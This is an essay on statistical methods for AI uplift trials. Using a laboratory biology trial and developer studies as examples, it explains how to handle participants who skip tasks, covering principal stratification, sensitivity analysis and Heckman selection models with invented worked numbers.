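On the main outcome, the AI arm was 1.4 percentage points behind, a difference of one person (95% confidence interval −9.9 to 6.9). The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4% in the two arms, and the trial had far fewer successes than it needed. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where the AI arm led by 13.6 points, though the interval included zero (−1.8 to 28.1).

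After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a single statistical model to all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit looks more likely than none, but the data are also consistent with AI having no effect or lowering the chance of success.

They also divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps and counted how many people in each arm reached each one. The AI arm was ahead at 21 of the 22, the exception being the final step of cloning. (Active Site's summary uses a different count, 16 of 17.)

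Twenty-one out of 22 is weaker evidence that AI helped throughout than it sounds, because the steps aren't independent. The first step of all four tasks is "started the task", as reported by the participant, and a person has to start a task before reaching any later step in it. Suppose 90 of 100 people start a task with AI and 70 of 100 start it without, and in both arms half of those who reach any step go on to the next. Then 45 people with AI and 35 without reach the second step, and about 22 and 17 reach the third. The AI arm is ahead at every step, even though the rate of progress after the start is the same in both.

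If the estimand counts task choice as part of AI's effect, that lead is a real benefit of access, because more people got further. But it is not 21 separate pieces of evidence that AI made people better at laboratory work.

Virus production, which depended on cell culture, has a similar pattern. In the internet arm, 9 of the 42 people who passed cell culture (21%) also produced virus. If the 53 who passed it in the AI arm had produced virus at the same rate, about 15% of that arm would have done so, compared with 12% of the internet arm. So a little under half of the AI arm's 6-point lead in virus production could come from more people passing cell culture. The numbers are small, but this is how an effect on one task can carry over into the score for another.

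Helping people start a task doesn't always help them finish it, as happened with cloning. Participants with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than those without it, but the two arms requested the *correct* materials at similar rates, and the models often supplied wrong DNA sequences. Slightly fewer people succeeded with AI than without. AI would have looked useful here if the researchers had measured only starts, but the success rate doesn't count failed attempts.

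### Which strategy the trial used

Hong and colleagues based their analysis plan on E9(R1) more explicitly than most uplift trials have. For the main outcome, they named discontinuation, withdrawal and protocol deviations as intercurrent events and chose a treatment policy strategy for all three. The 25 participants who left early or had low attendance stayed in the analysis as non-completers.

"Treatment policy" accurately describes how the trial handled people who merely attended less, because whatever they achieved still counted. The published figures suggest that the researchers also kept successes from people who later left. In cell culture, the AI arm had 53 successes and the internet arm had 42, of which 51 and 40 came from people who met the attendance rule. Two people in each arm therefore counted as successes without meeting that rule.

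A treatment policy strategy fits less well for people who left before succeeding. It would use their later results, but they had none because they no longer had access to the laboratory or the scoring. Scoring them as non-completers counts leaving as failure, which is in substance a composite strategy. ICH regards withdrawal from a study as a source of missing data, not as an intercurrent event. That would matter if the question were what these people could have achieved with more time. When the outcome is completing the sequence *within this trial*, no data are missing, because they didn't complete it.

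The label doesn't change the 5.2% and 6.6% figures, but it could mislead a reader who takes "treatment policy" to mean that the researchers followed every participant to the end.

"Intention to treat", the usual name for keeping everyone in their assigned arm, is no clearer. *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects*, a paper on internet-delivered therapies, describes two intention-to-treat trials. One stops measuring patients who quit treatment and fills in their results as though they had continued. The other keeps measuring them, so the two trials estimate different effects.

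The Active Site trial contains a similar contrast. Its main analysis counts a person who left in week three without succeeding as a non-completer. Its time-to-success analysis uses a hypothetical strategy, which ends that person's record on the day they left and treats them as someone who might have succeeded later. Both analyses are legitimate, but they estimate different things.

The trial doesn't list never starting a task as an intercurrent event. A participant who came to all 39 sessions but never tried the cloning task hadn't discontinued, withdrawn or broken the protocol, because the protocol let participants choose their tasks. The trial counts that person as not having succeeded at cloning, so it uses the composite strategy by default. I think this is the right strategy for estimating the effect of access to AI.

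This approach doesn't work when the outcome is something other than success, such as time. Researchers who expect participants to skip tasks should therefore name skipping in their plan and choose a strategy for handling it.

Hong and colleagues also repeated the analysis with only the 128 people who met the attendance rule, and the gap in cell culture grew to 17 points. But AI may have affected who kept attending, so without stronger assumptions, the results for this subgroup can only give a range of possible effects.

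### Why counting attempts among successful people brings selection back

The trial report also compares how many attempts people needed in order to succeed. The median for cell culture was three in the AI arm and four in the internet arm, and for the pipetting warm-up it was five and eight. These medians include only people who succeeded, so they don't directly measure how much AI helped. The cell culture comparison leaves out 24 people in the AI arm and 34 in the internet arm.

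Three invented people show what can go wrong:

| Person | Attempts needed without AI | Attempts needed with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Eve | 2 | 2 |
| Finn | 4 | 3 |
| Gita | never succeeds | 9 |

AI saves Finn an attempt, turns Gita's failure into a success and harms nobody. Yet the average number of attempts among successful people rises from 3 to 4.7, because it now includes Gita's attempts. AI can therefore look worse on this measure as it gets better at helping struggling people succeed.

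In the Active Site trial, the extra successes in cell culture may have come from people like Gita, in which case the drop from four attempts to three understates the benefit. But if people with AI gave up sooner after a bad start, mostly quick successes would remain in that arm, and the drop would overstate the benefit. We can't tell which of these happened from the number of attempts the successful people made.

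### Willingness and ability

Critics of the composite approach can fairly object that it mixes two things. AI may make people more willing to try, or better at the task, and the 8 points in example A don't distinguish them. Here are two other possible trials with 100 people per arm and the same overall result:

| Trial | Attempts, without and with AI | Success per attempt | Success per person |
|---|---|---|---|
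| Example A | 40 and 60 | 25% and 30% | 10% and 18% |
| AI changes only the number of attempts | 40 and 72 | 25% and 25% | 10% and 18% |
| AI changes only the success rate | 40 and 40 | 25% and 45% | 10% and 18% |

These results may have different consequences outside the trial. If AI helps mainly by getting people to try, it may do little for people who would have tried anyway, such as employees with a deadline or an attacker already determined to act. An 8-point gain among volunteers who could skip the task might not occur in either group.

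Researchers can reduce the problem by also reporting a separate analysis of the intercurrent event itself, as ICH suggests. In example A, that is the effect of AI on attempts, which is 20 points (60% against 40%). This comparison is as fair as the one that gives 8 points, since both include everyone randomised. Readers who see both results know that AI encouraged a lot of people to try, but not how much it improved the work of people who would have tried regardless. They can't work that out from the success rates per attempt either.

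A harder objection is that the trial itself can cause people not to start tasks. The METR developer finished none of the no-AI tasks, but at a company with no AI tools, the same developer would have had to do such work by hand. Counting the unfinished tasks as failures would overstate how useful AI is, because part of the effect would come from reluctance to work without a tool the person normally has.

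Kahan and colleagues say that a treatment policy strategy describes ordinary practice only if the event would also happen in ordinary practice, and that researchers shouldn't use a composite strategy for an event that can affect only one arm. Only participants in the no-AI arm can refuse to work without AI, but participants in either arm can have no idea where to begin.

The Active Site trial provides some hints about this. Between week two and week eight, people in the internet arm became more convinced that AI would have helped them, which might have discouraged them from starting new tasks. But both arms reported similar effort and frustration. This is only mildly reassuring, because participants answered those questions about tasks they were working on, not tasks they had left alone.

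Asking people why they didn't start a task would help. ICH allows researchers to define an intercurrent event by its cause and to use different strategies for different causes. A trial could count not starting as a failure when the participant says "I didn't know how to begin." When the participant says "I didn't want to do this without AI," it could instead estimate the hypothetical outcome if that person had gone ahead. Only the second approach needs further assumptions, but both depend on participants giving honest reasons.

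### When the outcome is time

Someone who never tried a task can be counted as not succeeding, but there is no natural value for the hours they took. Entering zero would make skipping the task look better than doing it. Kahan and colleagues describe the same problem in covid trials, where a patient who dies may spend fewer days on a ventilator than one who recovers, so death can look like a good result.

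One solution is a time cap, which counts every unfinished task as taking a fixed number of hours. Suppose developers have ten tasks in each arm. Without AI, they finish eight, averaging 5 hours each, and never start the other two. With AI, they finish all ten, averaging 5.5 hours each. No finished task takes more than 10 hours.

| Treatment of the two unstarted tasks | Average without AI | Average with AI | Hours saved by AI |
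|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 5.0 | 5.5 | −0.5 |
| Count each as 10 hours | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Count each as 20 hours | 8.0 | 5.5 | 2.5 |

The developers' work is the same in every row, but changing the cap takes AI from wasting half an hour per task to saving two and a half hours. Each cap defines a different estimand, so researchers need to choose the cap before they see the data and have a reason for it, such as a deadline after which the work is of no use.

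In the Active Site trial, the end of the study was a natural cap on time to success. For cell culture, Hong and colleagues calculated the average time to success, stopping the clock at day 53 for people who hadn't succeeded. The average was 33.3 days with AI and 39.3 without, which they describe as reaching success about six days earlier.

Part of that gap reflects how many people succeeded rather than how fast they were. If every success in both arms had taken exactly 30 days, the AI arm's higher success rate would still have produced a gap of

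$$(0.688 - 0.553) \times (53 - 30) \approx 3.1 \text{ days}.$$

The six-day difference is a sound summary of how access to AI affected progress across the whole arm, but it doesn't mean that a person who would have succeeded without it did so six days sooner.

Ranking participants avoids having to assign a completion time to those who failed. The researcher orders everyone in each arm from fastest to slowest, puts those who never finished at the bottom, and compares the two medians. For cell culture, the estimated median was 31 days with AI and 45 without, a gap of 14 days, compared with six using the capped average. Cloning and virus production have no median to compare because most people in both arms never succeeded. A researcher could instead pair people at random across the arms and count how often the one with AI finishes first. This works even when most people fail, but it doesn't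 measure the effect in hours or days.

Ranking still assumes that never starting is worse than the slowest finish. That assumption is easy to defend in a security trial, since someone who never tries poses less of a threat than someone who takes two months. But a developer who skips a low-value task to spend the day on something better may have made the right decision, and a ranking would put them below a colleague who spent forty hours on the skipped task.

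## The case for comparing only tasks that would be attempted either way

Time caps and rankings both put a value on skipping a task, and that value can decide the result. Researchers can avoid choosing that value by comparing the arms only on tasks that people would attempt with or without AI. Those tasks have real completion times in both arms, but they are difficult to find.

The statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin introduced this approach in 2002 as *principal stratification*. It groups participants by what they would do in both arms, rather than by whether they actually attempted the task, which AI can change. Someone who would attempt the task only with AI belongs to the same group before random assignment and whichever arm they are assigned to. Random assignment therefore balances these groups between the arms, just as it balances age, so comparing the arms within one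 group is fair.

### The four strata

One optional task gives four principal strata, shown here with the four invented people from the start:

| | Would attempt with AI | Would skip with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Would attempt without AI | Always-attempters (Ana, Ben) | No-AI-only attempters (nobody) |
| Would skip without AI | AI-only attempters (Chloe) | Never-attempters (Dan) |

Suppose the outcome is the hours the task takes. Ana and Ben would each have a figure in either arm, so the effect of AI on them is one figure minus the other. Chloe would have a figure only with AI, which leaves nothing to subtract it from, and Dan would have none at all. The estimand is therefore the average effect among always-attempters:

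$$E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid A(1) = A(0) = 1].$$

In medicine, the same problem arises when patients die before researchers can measure their quality of life. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, uses an invented drug trial to show how misleading a comparison of survivors can be. In the trial, 20% of patients would survive either way, and the drug raises their quality-of-life score from 700 to 900. Another 40% would survive only with the drug, with a score of 600, and 20% only without it, with a score of 800. The remaining 20% would die either way. Survivors average 700 with the drug and 750 without it, so the drug appears to do harm, even though it adds 200 points for the only patients who would have a score in both arms.

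If researchers knew everyone's stratum, they could compare the always-attempters in the two arms. But they see each person in only one arm, so without further assumptions, the attempters in each arm are a mixture of two strata, and so are the skippers.

### Always-attempters in example A

Monotonicity, the assumption that AI deters nobody from attempting the task, rules out no-AI-only attempters. In example A, the 40 people who attempted the task without AI must then all be always-attempters. The lottery put about the same share of always-attempters in the AI arm, so about 40 of the 60 people who attempted the task there are always-attempters, and the other 20 or so are AI-only attempters. The 40 people in the AI arm who skipped the task are never-attempters.

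An analyst who accepts monotonicity can therefore label 80 of the 200 people, but not the 60 attempters in the AI arm, whose results matter most. Monotonicity may also be false, since a chatbot that explains how much work a task involves might discourage someone who would otherwise have started it. Ding and Lu (2016), in *Principal stratification analysis using principal scores*, note that trial data generally can't test the assumption, except when fewer people attempt the task in the treated arm.

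Without AI, the always-attempters succeeded 25% of the time. Let *a* be their success rate with AI, and *b* the success rate of the AI-only attempters. Together these two groups succeeded 30% of the time, so

$$\tfrac{2}{3}a + \tfrac{1}{3}b = 0.30.$$

This is one equation with two unknowns. If all 18 successes came from always-attempters, *b* is zero and *a* is 18 out of 40, or 45%. If all 18 came from the 20 AI-only attempters, *a* is zero. The effect of AI on always-attempters therefore lies anywhere between −25 and +20 percentage points. The lower extreme, in which everyone who would have tried anyway fails with AI and 90% of the AI-only attempters succeed, is consistent with the counts, though hardly anyone would believe it.

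Zhang and Rubin (2003), in *Estimation of Causal Effects via Principal Stratification When Some Outcomes are Truncated*, proposed an assumption that rules out such cases. In an uplift trial, it means assuming that always-attempters do at least as well with AI as the people who attempt the task only because they have AI. Then *a* is at least as large as *b*, so *a* is at least 30%, and the effect lies between +5 and +20.

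That is believable if the extra attempters are mostly beginners, and doubtful if they are capable people who had found the task too tedious. Information from before assignment can help an analyst decide. Suppose that half the people in each arm of example A are experienced and half are beginners:

| | Attempted without AI | Succeeded without AI | Attempted with AI | Succeeded with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
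| Experienced | 30 | 9 | 35 | 14 |
| Beginners | 10 | 1 | 25 | 4 |
| Everyone | 40 | 10 | 60 | 18 |

An additional 15 beginners and five experienced people attempted the task with AI. Under monotonicity, beginners make up three quarters of the AI-only attempters but a quarter of the always-attempters. This supports Zhang and Rubin's assumption but doesn't prove it, because the AI-only attempters may also be unusually good at using AI.

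False assumptions can narrow the range of possible effects so much that it excludes the true one. In Rubin's drug trial, the data alone put the effect on patients who would survive either way between −200 and +200. Assuming monotonicity narrows the range to between −150 and 0, and adding Zhang and Rubin's assumption narrows it to between −50 and 0. Both assumptions are false in this example, and the true effect is +200.

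### Principal ignorability and principal scores

An analyst can get a single number by assuming that always-attempters and AI-only attempters do equally well with AI. In example A, both groups then succeed 30% of the time, and the effect on always-attempters is +5 points. This equals the simple gain per attempt, so anyone who reads that gain as the effect of AI on always-attempters implicitly makes the same assumption.

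Across a whole trial, there is little reason to expect always-attempters and AI-only attempters to succeed equally often with AI, because the AI-only attempters may be mostly beginners. Equal success is more plausible among people with the same covariates (characteristics recorded before assignment). *Principal ignorability* is the assumption that, among such people, success with AI doesn't depend on which group they belong to. Under monotonicity, the always-attempters' results without AI are already known, so estimating the effect on them requires no corresponding assumption about the no-AI arm.

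In the table above, experienced people succeed 40% of the time with AI and beginners 16%. If those rates apply equally to both strata, the 30 experienced always-attempters and ten beginners would have 12 and 1.6 successes, or 34% overall, and the effect would be +9 points. Taking experience into account nearly doubles the estimate, because the weaker newcomers had lowered the success rate with AI.

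With many covariates, analysts use *principal scores*, which are the estimated chances that someone with given characteristics belongs to each stratum. Let p<sub>1</sub>(x) be the share of people with characteristics x who attempt the task with AI, and p<sub>0</sub>(x) the share who attempt it without. Under monotonicity, p<sub>0</sub>(x) is the share of always-attempters among them. Each attempter in the AI arm gets the weight

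$$w(x) = \frac{p_0(x)}{p_1(x)},$$

which is the chance that this attempter would also have tried without AI. It is 0.6/0.7, or about 86%, for experienced people and 0.2/0.5, or 40%, for beginners. The weighted success rate is again 34%.

Ding and Lu recommend constructing the weights without looking at the outcomes, so that nobody can keep adjusting them until a favourable result appears. They also describe checking the weights by comparing the attempters in the two arms, who should be similar on every recorded characteristic after weighting. Here both groups have three experienced people for every beginner. If a real trial failed this check, the analyst would need a better model of who attempts the task.

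Passing the check doesn't establish principal ignorability, because the strata may still differ in a trait the trial didn't record. Determination is a likely example, and few trials measure it well. Someone who would start a hard task without help is probably also more likely to persist with it.

The most helpful covariates predict both whether someone will attempt the task and how well they will do. Rubin gives a second version of his drug trial in which quality of life at the start separates the four strata almost perfectly, and the analyst recovers the +200. Uplift trials could come closer to this by asking each participant, before assignment, how likely they would be to start the task with AI and without it. These questions would be easy to ask, but I don't expect the answers to separate the strata nearly as well as Rubin's covariate does.

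### How far principal ignorability can be wrong

Since the data can't confirm principal ignorability, Ding and Lu argue that analysts should always show what happens when it fails. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also requires sensitivity analyses, which means recalculating a result under different assumptions. Ding and Lu's version varies the ratio of *b* to *a*. In example A, without covariates, it gives:

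| Success of AI-only attempters relative to always-attempters | Always-attempters' success with AI | Effect on always-attempters |
|---|---|---|
| None succeed | 45% | +20 points |
| Half as high | 36% | +11 |
| Equal | 30% | +5 |
| 1.6 times as high | 25% | 0 |
| Twice as high | 22.5% | −2.5 |

If AI had no effect on the people who would have attempted the task either way, the people it drew in must have succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 25% for everyone else who attempted it. That would be surprising if most of the people drawn in were beginners, but less so if they were skilled people who would otherwise have skipped the task because it was dull.

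Chen, Harhay and Li (2026), in *Beyond principal ignorability*, connect such a ratio to an unrecorded trait. If the trait is at most R times as common in one stratum as in the other, and changes the chance of success by a factor of at most T, the two strata's success rates can differ by a factor of at most

$$\frac{RT}{R+T-1}.$$

A factor of 1.6 would eliminate the 5-point effect, so if R and T are equal, each must be about 2.6. An analyst who rules out only factors above 2 would report an effect between −2.5 and +11 points. This range is much narrower than −25 to +20 but still includes zero.

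*Sharp sensitivity bounds and maximin policy learning under violations of principal ignorability* (Park, Lu and Yang, 2026) shows how to get narrower ranges for outcomes such as hours or quality scores by using the full distribution of results as well as the average. In one example, a hidden stratum makes up half of an observed group whose scores run from 0 to 1 and average 0.5. For a fixed departure from principal ignorability, the stratum's mean could be between 0.17 and 0.83 based on the average alone. If the scores are spread evenly, the range shrinks to between 0.33 and 0.67. The method gives no improvement when the outcome is success or failure, because the success rate already describes the whole distribution.

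Park and colleagues also reanalysed a lottery in Oregon that gave low-income households a chance to apply for public health insurance. They estimated its effect on the mental health of people who would enrol only if they won. Modest departures from principal ignorability were enough to make the data compatible with no effect. Uplift trials are usually much smaller, so their estimates would also have considerable random error.

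### When each task has its own coin flip

In trials that randomise tasks, such as METR's, a stratum consists of person-task pairs instead of people. A developer might fix a release-blocking bug with or without AI, but tidy up old code only with AI. The first pair is always-attempted and the second is AI-only. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) calls this kind of design "interleaved", because each person moves between conditions from task to task.

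Developers who are most willing to work without AI count most in an average over tasks that would be attempted either way, because they contribute the most tasks. The METR developer who completed none of the no-AI tasks would probably contribute very little to a comparison of tasks that people would complete in either condition. Analysts also can't treat 200 tasks from ten developers as 200 independent results when calculating the margin of error.

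The definition of the strata assumes that whether a developer attempts a task depends only on that task's coin flip, which may not hold when time is limited. A developer with time for only one of two tasks may do the one that allows AI and drop the other. If both flips had prohibited AI, the developer might have done the dropped task by hand. The dropped task therefore has no fixed stratum, because whether the developer attempts it also depends on the other task's flip.

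Randomising people instead of tasks changes which tasks fall into each stratum. A developer who has no AI for the entire trial can't put a task aside in favour of one that allows AI, so a task that is AI-only in an interleaved trial may be always-attempted when people are randomised. The two designs can therefore give different effects for "always-attempted tasks" even if both estimates are correct.

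### What AI trials have done instead

No published AI uplift trial appears to have used principal stratification to handle skipped or unfinished tasks. The closest study is *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), which uses the method to analyze a court experiment. In randomly selected cases, a judge received an algorithm's risk scores and recommendation before deciding whether to release the defendant. However, the judge couldn't skip the cases that came without scores.

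The method would be useful for comparisons made in several AI trials. *Empowering Clinical Trial Design through AI* (2025) tested PowerGPT, a tool for choosing statistical tests and sample sizes, on 36 people, and analysed times only for scenarios in which both tasks were completed. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) tested an AI agent for administrators of Microsoft's Entra software. On two of its four tasks, the trial compared times only among people who answered correctly. If AI helps more people finish or answer correctly, these comparisons are between different kinds of people.

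In the example of three invented people who needed different numbers of attempts, principal stratification leaves out Gita because she succeeds only with AI. The other two, Eve and Finn, need an average of 3 attempts without AI and 2.5 with it, so AI now looks helpful instead of harmful.

Among the novices who passed cell culture in the Active Site trial, 9 of 42 in the internet arm (21%) and 14 of 53 in the AI arm (26%) produced virus. The arms were almost equal in size, so if AI stopped nobody from passing cell culture, a rough estimate is that 43 of those 53 would have passed without it and ten would not.

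The 43 must include at least four of the 14 successes and at most all of them, so their success rate was between 9% and 33%. Among novices who would have reached virus production anyway, the effect of AI on success at that stage was therefore between −12 and +11 percentage points. If these novices did at least as well as the other ten, the range narrows to between +5 and +11. The narrower range looks more encouraging than it should because it doesn't account for chance, and the trial was too small to establish even that AI helped people pass cell culture.

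### Whether this is the effect anyone wants

In *Principal Stratification* (2011), Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, asks whether the method is a goal or a tool, and writes that frameworks should "serve, not alter research questions." He accepts the method when researchers really want to know about one stratum, such as patients who would survive either way, but objects when they replace their original question with one about a stratum because that is what the method can answer.

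Pearl's main example is research into direct effects, the part of an effect that doesn't pass through some intermediate step. Suppose a researcher wants to know how much AI improves people's work, apart from getting them to start. Principal stratification excludes everyone who started only because of AI, and they may be the people AI helps most. Pearl would instead define what each person would achieve with and without AI if something made them attempt the task. This is the hypothetical strategy, and it also requires assumptions about the never-attempters.

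I think Pearl's objection is stronger for skipped tasks than for deaths. A dead patient has no quality of life for a researcher to imagine, but a manager can tell an employee to do a task the employee would have skipped. An effect on performance therefore makes sense for people other than the always-attempters. The always-attempters are the only group for whom the trial provides results in both arms, which is a good practical reason to study them but doesn't make them the right group for every decision.

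Dawid and Didelez (2012) argue in *Imagine a Can Opener* that analysts assume each person belongs to a stratum, though in most cases no measurement before treatment could reveal which one. People often don't react as they said they would, and whether someone starts an optional task may depend on how they slept. If so, there may be no settled fact about what that person would have done in the other arm.

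This is a serious problem for borderline tasks. It matters less for an urgent bug that a developer would almost certainly fix with or without AI. In a trial with mostly urgent tasks, the set of tasks that would be attempted either way would be fairly stable.

Dawid and Didelez also object that nobody can identify the stratum when deciding whom to treat. Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen, a statistician, made the same point in a panel discussion published as *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*. His example was the effect of an HIV vaccine on the amount of virus in people who would become infected whether or not they were vaccinated. "You have no idea who those individuals are," he said, adding that behaviour often changes once a trial's results come out.

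Devan Mehrotra, whose team had used such a stratum for the main analysis of a vaccine trial, defended the choice on the grounds that the vaccine was less likely to prevent infection. When a vaccine prevents few infections, most people who become infected would have become infected anyway, and it is reasonable to ask whether the vaccine makes their illness milder.

The equivalent defence for an uplift trial is that employers and security agencies don't need to identify individual always-attempters. When people will do the task regardless, the effect on always-attempters is a closer guide than the effect of access to AI. The estimate for always-attempters may still not apply outside the trial, because who counts as an always-attempter depends on the trial's incentives. A $50 bonus could turn never-attempters into always-attempters, and a paid volunteer who tries a laboratory task without AI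 is not much like a determined attacker.

*Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* warns that the effect in a stratum may be of little use for decisions when few people, or none, belong to it. Under monotonicity, the share of always-attempters equals the attempt rate in the no-AI arm, which is 40% in example A but could be 2% for a task so daunting that almost nobody tries it without AI. In that case, a government worried about the people whom AI persuades to try would learn nothing about them from the effect on always-attempters.

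## The case for modelling how tasks are chosen

Principal stratification can't show how much AI would help if everyone attempted the task, which is what an employer who assigns work wants to know. Economists try to estimate this by modelling the decision to attempt a task alongside the result. They use the link between the two to predict how the people who skipped the task would have done.

James Heckman developed the standard version while studying women's wages. Researchers can see wages only for women who work, who may differ from other women in what they could earn. In the working paper *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (1977, final version 1979), Heckman showed that the missing wages cause the same kind of error as leaving an important variable out of a regression. If analysts can calculate that variable, they can correct the error by adding it to the regression.

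### Two equations and a correction term

The *outcome equation* describes how well person i would do on the task, whether or not they attempt it:

$$Y_i^* = x_i\beta + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here x<sub>i</sub> stands for recorded characteristics such as experience, β for their effects, and ε<sub>i</sub> for everything unrecorded that affects the result. The *selection equation* describes whether the person attempts the task:

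$$A_i = 1 \text{ if } w_i\gamma + u_i > 0, \text{ and } A_i = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The recorded characteristics w<sub>i</sub> may include some that are not in x<sub>i</sub>, and u<sub>i</sub> is the person's unrecorded willingness to try. The model assumes that ε and u are jointly normal, with standard deviations σ and 1 and correlation ρ. If ρ is positive, people unusually willing to attempt the task also do unusually well at it. If ρ is negative, the people who skip it would have done better than those who try, perhaps because capable people find the task tedious.

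Among the people who attempt the task, the average result is then

$$E[Y_i \mid A_i=1] = x_i\beta + \rho\sigma\,\lambda(w_i\gamma), \qquad \lambda(c)=\frac{\phi(c)}{\Phi(c)}.$$

Φ(c) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below c, which here is the chance of attempting the task, and φ(c) is the height of the curve at c. The ratio λ = φ(c)/Φ(c), called the *inverse Mills ratio*, is the average unrecorded willingness of the people who attempt the task. It is 0.05 when 98% of people attempt the task and 2.42 when only 2% do, because those few are exceptionally willing. Multiplying λ by ρσ converts willingness into points on the outcome.

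Heckman's procedure has two steps. The analyst first uses data on all participants, including those who skipped the task, to predict who attempts it with a probit regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. The analyst uses this regression to calculate λ for each attempter, then runs an ordinary regression on the attempters alone, with λ as an extra variable. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, and the other coefficients estimate β for everyone. The usual margins of error need adjusting because λ is an estimate. Many analysts now fit both equations at once by maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed data most probable.

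Correcting for selection doesn't always change the estimates much. Using a 1967 survey of women aged 30 to 44, Heckman found evidence of selection bias in estimates of how much women worked, but little in estimates of their hourly wages.

The first step requires a record of the tasks that dropped out. A trial has a record of skipped tasks, but not of withheld tasks unless the researchers copied the developer's backlog in advance.

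### Why each arm needs its own correction

Suppose that reviewers score finished work out of 100, and 40% of people attempt the task without AI and 60% with it. Attempters average 60 points without AI and 62 with it. At these attempt rates, λ is 0.966 in the no-AI arm and 0.644 in the AI arm. It is higher in the no-AI arm because the smaller group of attempters is more strongly selected.

If ρσ is 5 in both arms, willingness raises the attempters' average by 4.8 points without AI and 3.2 with it. Subtracting these gives the averages if everyone had attempted the task, which are 55.2 without AI and 58.8 with it, so the effect of AI is 3.6 points instead of 2. Subtracting the same amount from both arms would have left the effect at 2.

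AI may also change what kind of person attempts the task, and therefore ρσ itself. Without AI, the people who try may be mostly the skilled ones. With AI, they may be mostly people who like chatbots, which might have nothing to do with skill. If ρσ were 5 without AI and 0 with it, the effect would be 6.8 points. In general, if μ<sub>1</sub> and μ<sub>0</sub> are the averages that everyone would reach with and without AI, the difference between the attempters is

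$$(\mu_1-\mu_0) + \rho_1\sigma_1\lambda(c_1) - \rho_0\sigma_0\lambda(c_0).$$

Without covariates, the two-step procedure can't estimate these corrections. Everyone in an arm has the same λ, so the second regression can't separate the effect of λ from the effect of AI.

### Example A under different correlations

In example A the outcome is success or failure, which calls for a different version of the model. Stata's *heckprobit*, the manual entry for a command in the statistical software Stata, credits it to work by Van de Ven and Van Praag in 1981. A person succeeds if an unseen performance score is above zero, and the researcher learns whether it is only if the person attempts the task. Without covariates, the share of an arm that both attempts the task and succeeds is

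$$P(A=1, Y=1) = \Phi_2(c, b; \rho),$$

where Φ<sub>2</sub> is the two-variable version of Φ. The attempt rate is Φ(c), and Φ(b) is the success rate if everyone attempted, which is what the employer wants to know.

The extreme cases can be calculated without special functions. At a correlation of +1, ranking people by willingness to try gives the same order as ranking them by performance, so the 40 people who tried in the no-AI arm are the best 40 of the 100. Since 30 of them failed, all 60 people who skipped would have failed too, and the success rate if everyone tried is 10%. The same reasoning gives 18% in the AI arm. The effect is +8 points, the same as when non-attempts count as failures, because here everyone who skipped would have failed.

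At −1 the rankings are opposite. The no-AI attempters are the 40 least capable people, and since ten of them succeeded, all 60 who skipped would have succeeded too, for a total of 70 successes out of 100. In the AI arm, 18 people succeeded and the 40 who skipped would have, for a total of 58. The effect is −12 points because more capable people skipped in the no-AI arm.

At zero, the people who skipped would have done as well as those who tried, so the rates are 25% and 30%.

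| Correlation between attempting and succeeding | Success without AI if everyone attempted | Success with AI if everyone attempted | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 70% | 58% | −12 |
| −0.5 | 44.7% | 43.4% | −1 |
| 0 | 25% | 30% | +5 |
| +0.5 | 13.7% | 21.1% | +7 |
| +1 | 10% | 18% | +8 |

The effect is zero at a correlation of about −0.4. Every row fits the data perfectly. The model has five unknowns even when both arms share one correlation, but the trial supplies only four numbers: an attempt rate and a success rate in each arm. If the correlation can differ between the arms, the effect could be anything from −52 to +48.

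*On identification and estimation of Heckman models* (Cook, Lee and Newberger, 2021) recommends a table of this kind when researchers have no better information. The analyst fixes the correlation at several plausible values and shows how the answer changes. Readers must then judge which values are plausible. A strongly negative correlation is easier to believe for a dull chore than for a task that baffles beginners. Most of the table's other rows favour AI.

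### Randomising the payment

To estimate the correlation, researchers need what economists call an *instrument*, something that changes whether people attempt the task but doesn't otherwise affect how well they do. The assumption that it has no other effect is the *exclusion restriction*. In studies of women's wages, researchers have used the number of children at home, but children might well affect wages directly. A convenient characteristic from a participant questionnaire would usually have the same weakness. Researchers can create a better instrument by randomising how much they pay people to attempt the task.

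Suppose the researchers in example A enlarge the no-AI arm and offer a randomly chosen half of it a bonus for attempting the task, and the bonus raises attempts from 40 to 60 per 100 people. If the correlation is +1, the 20 extra attempters all fail and there are still ten successes per 100 people. If it is zero, five of the 20 succeed, making 15. If it is −1, all 20 succeed, making 30. The rows of the table now predict different results, so the researchers can use the trial to distinguish between them.

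The bonus can also be used to correct average scores. In the no-AI arm of the scoring example, suppose it raises the attempt rate from 40% to 60% and lowers the attempters' average from 60 to 58.4, because the people it brings in do worse. A fall of 1.6 points as λ falls by 0.322 implies that ρσ is about 5. The researchers can then correct the no-AI average to 55.2 without guessing. They would randomise the bonus in the AI arm as well, because ρσ may be different there.

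The bonus also allows a simpler comparison. With it, 60% of the no-AI arm attempts the task, the same share as in the AI arm without a bonus. If AI and money persuade people to try in the same order, from most to least willing, the two groups contain the same kinds of people. The average is 62 with AI and 58.4 without, so the effect of AI on the most willing 60% is 3.6 points. This calculation doesn't use the bell curve. Estimating the effect on the remaining 40% still requires it, unless the researchers can pay enough to get nearly everyone to try.

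Money and AI may well attract different people, though. One programmer might start a tedious migration for $100 but not for access to a chatbot, and another might do the reverse. The people attempting the task would then differ even if the attempt rates were equal.

METR's pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour is not an instrument of this kind, because other things changed between its two trials. The first trial ran from February to June 2025, and coding agents were more widely used by the time the second began that August. Only ten of the second trial's 57 developers had taken part in the first, and the others came from a wider range of projects. METR thinks the lower rate probably made developers more selective, but nobody can separate its effect from those of the new tools and participants. If METR had randomly offered $150 to half the developers in the second trial, it could have measured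 the effect of pay directly.

### Evidence from surveys

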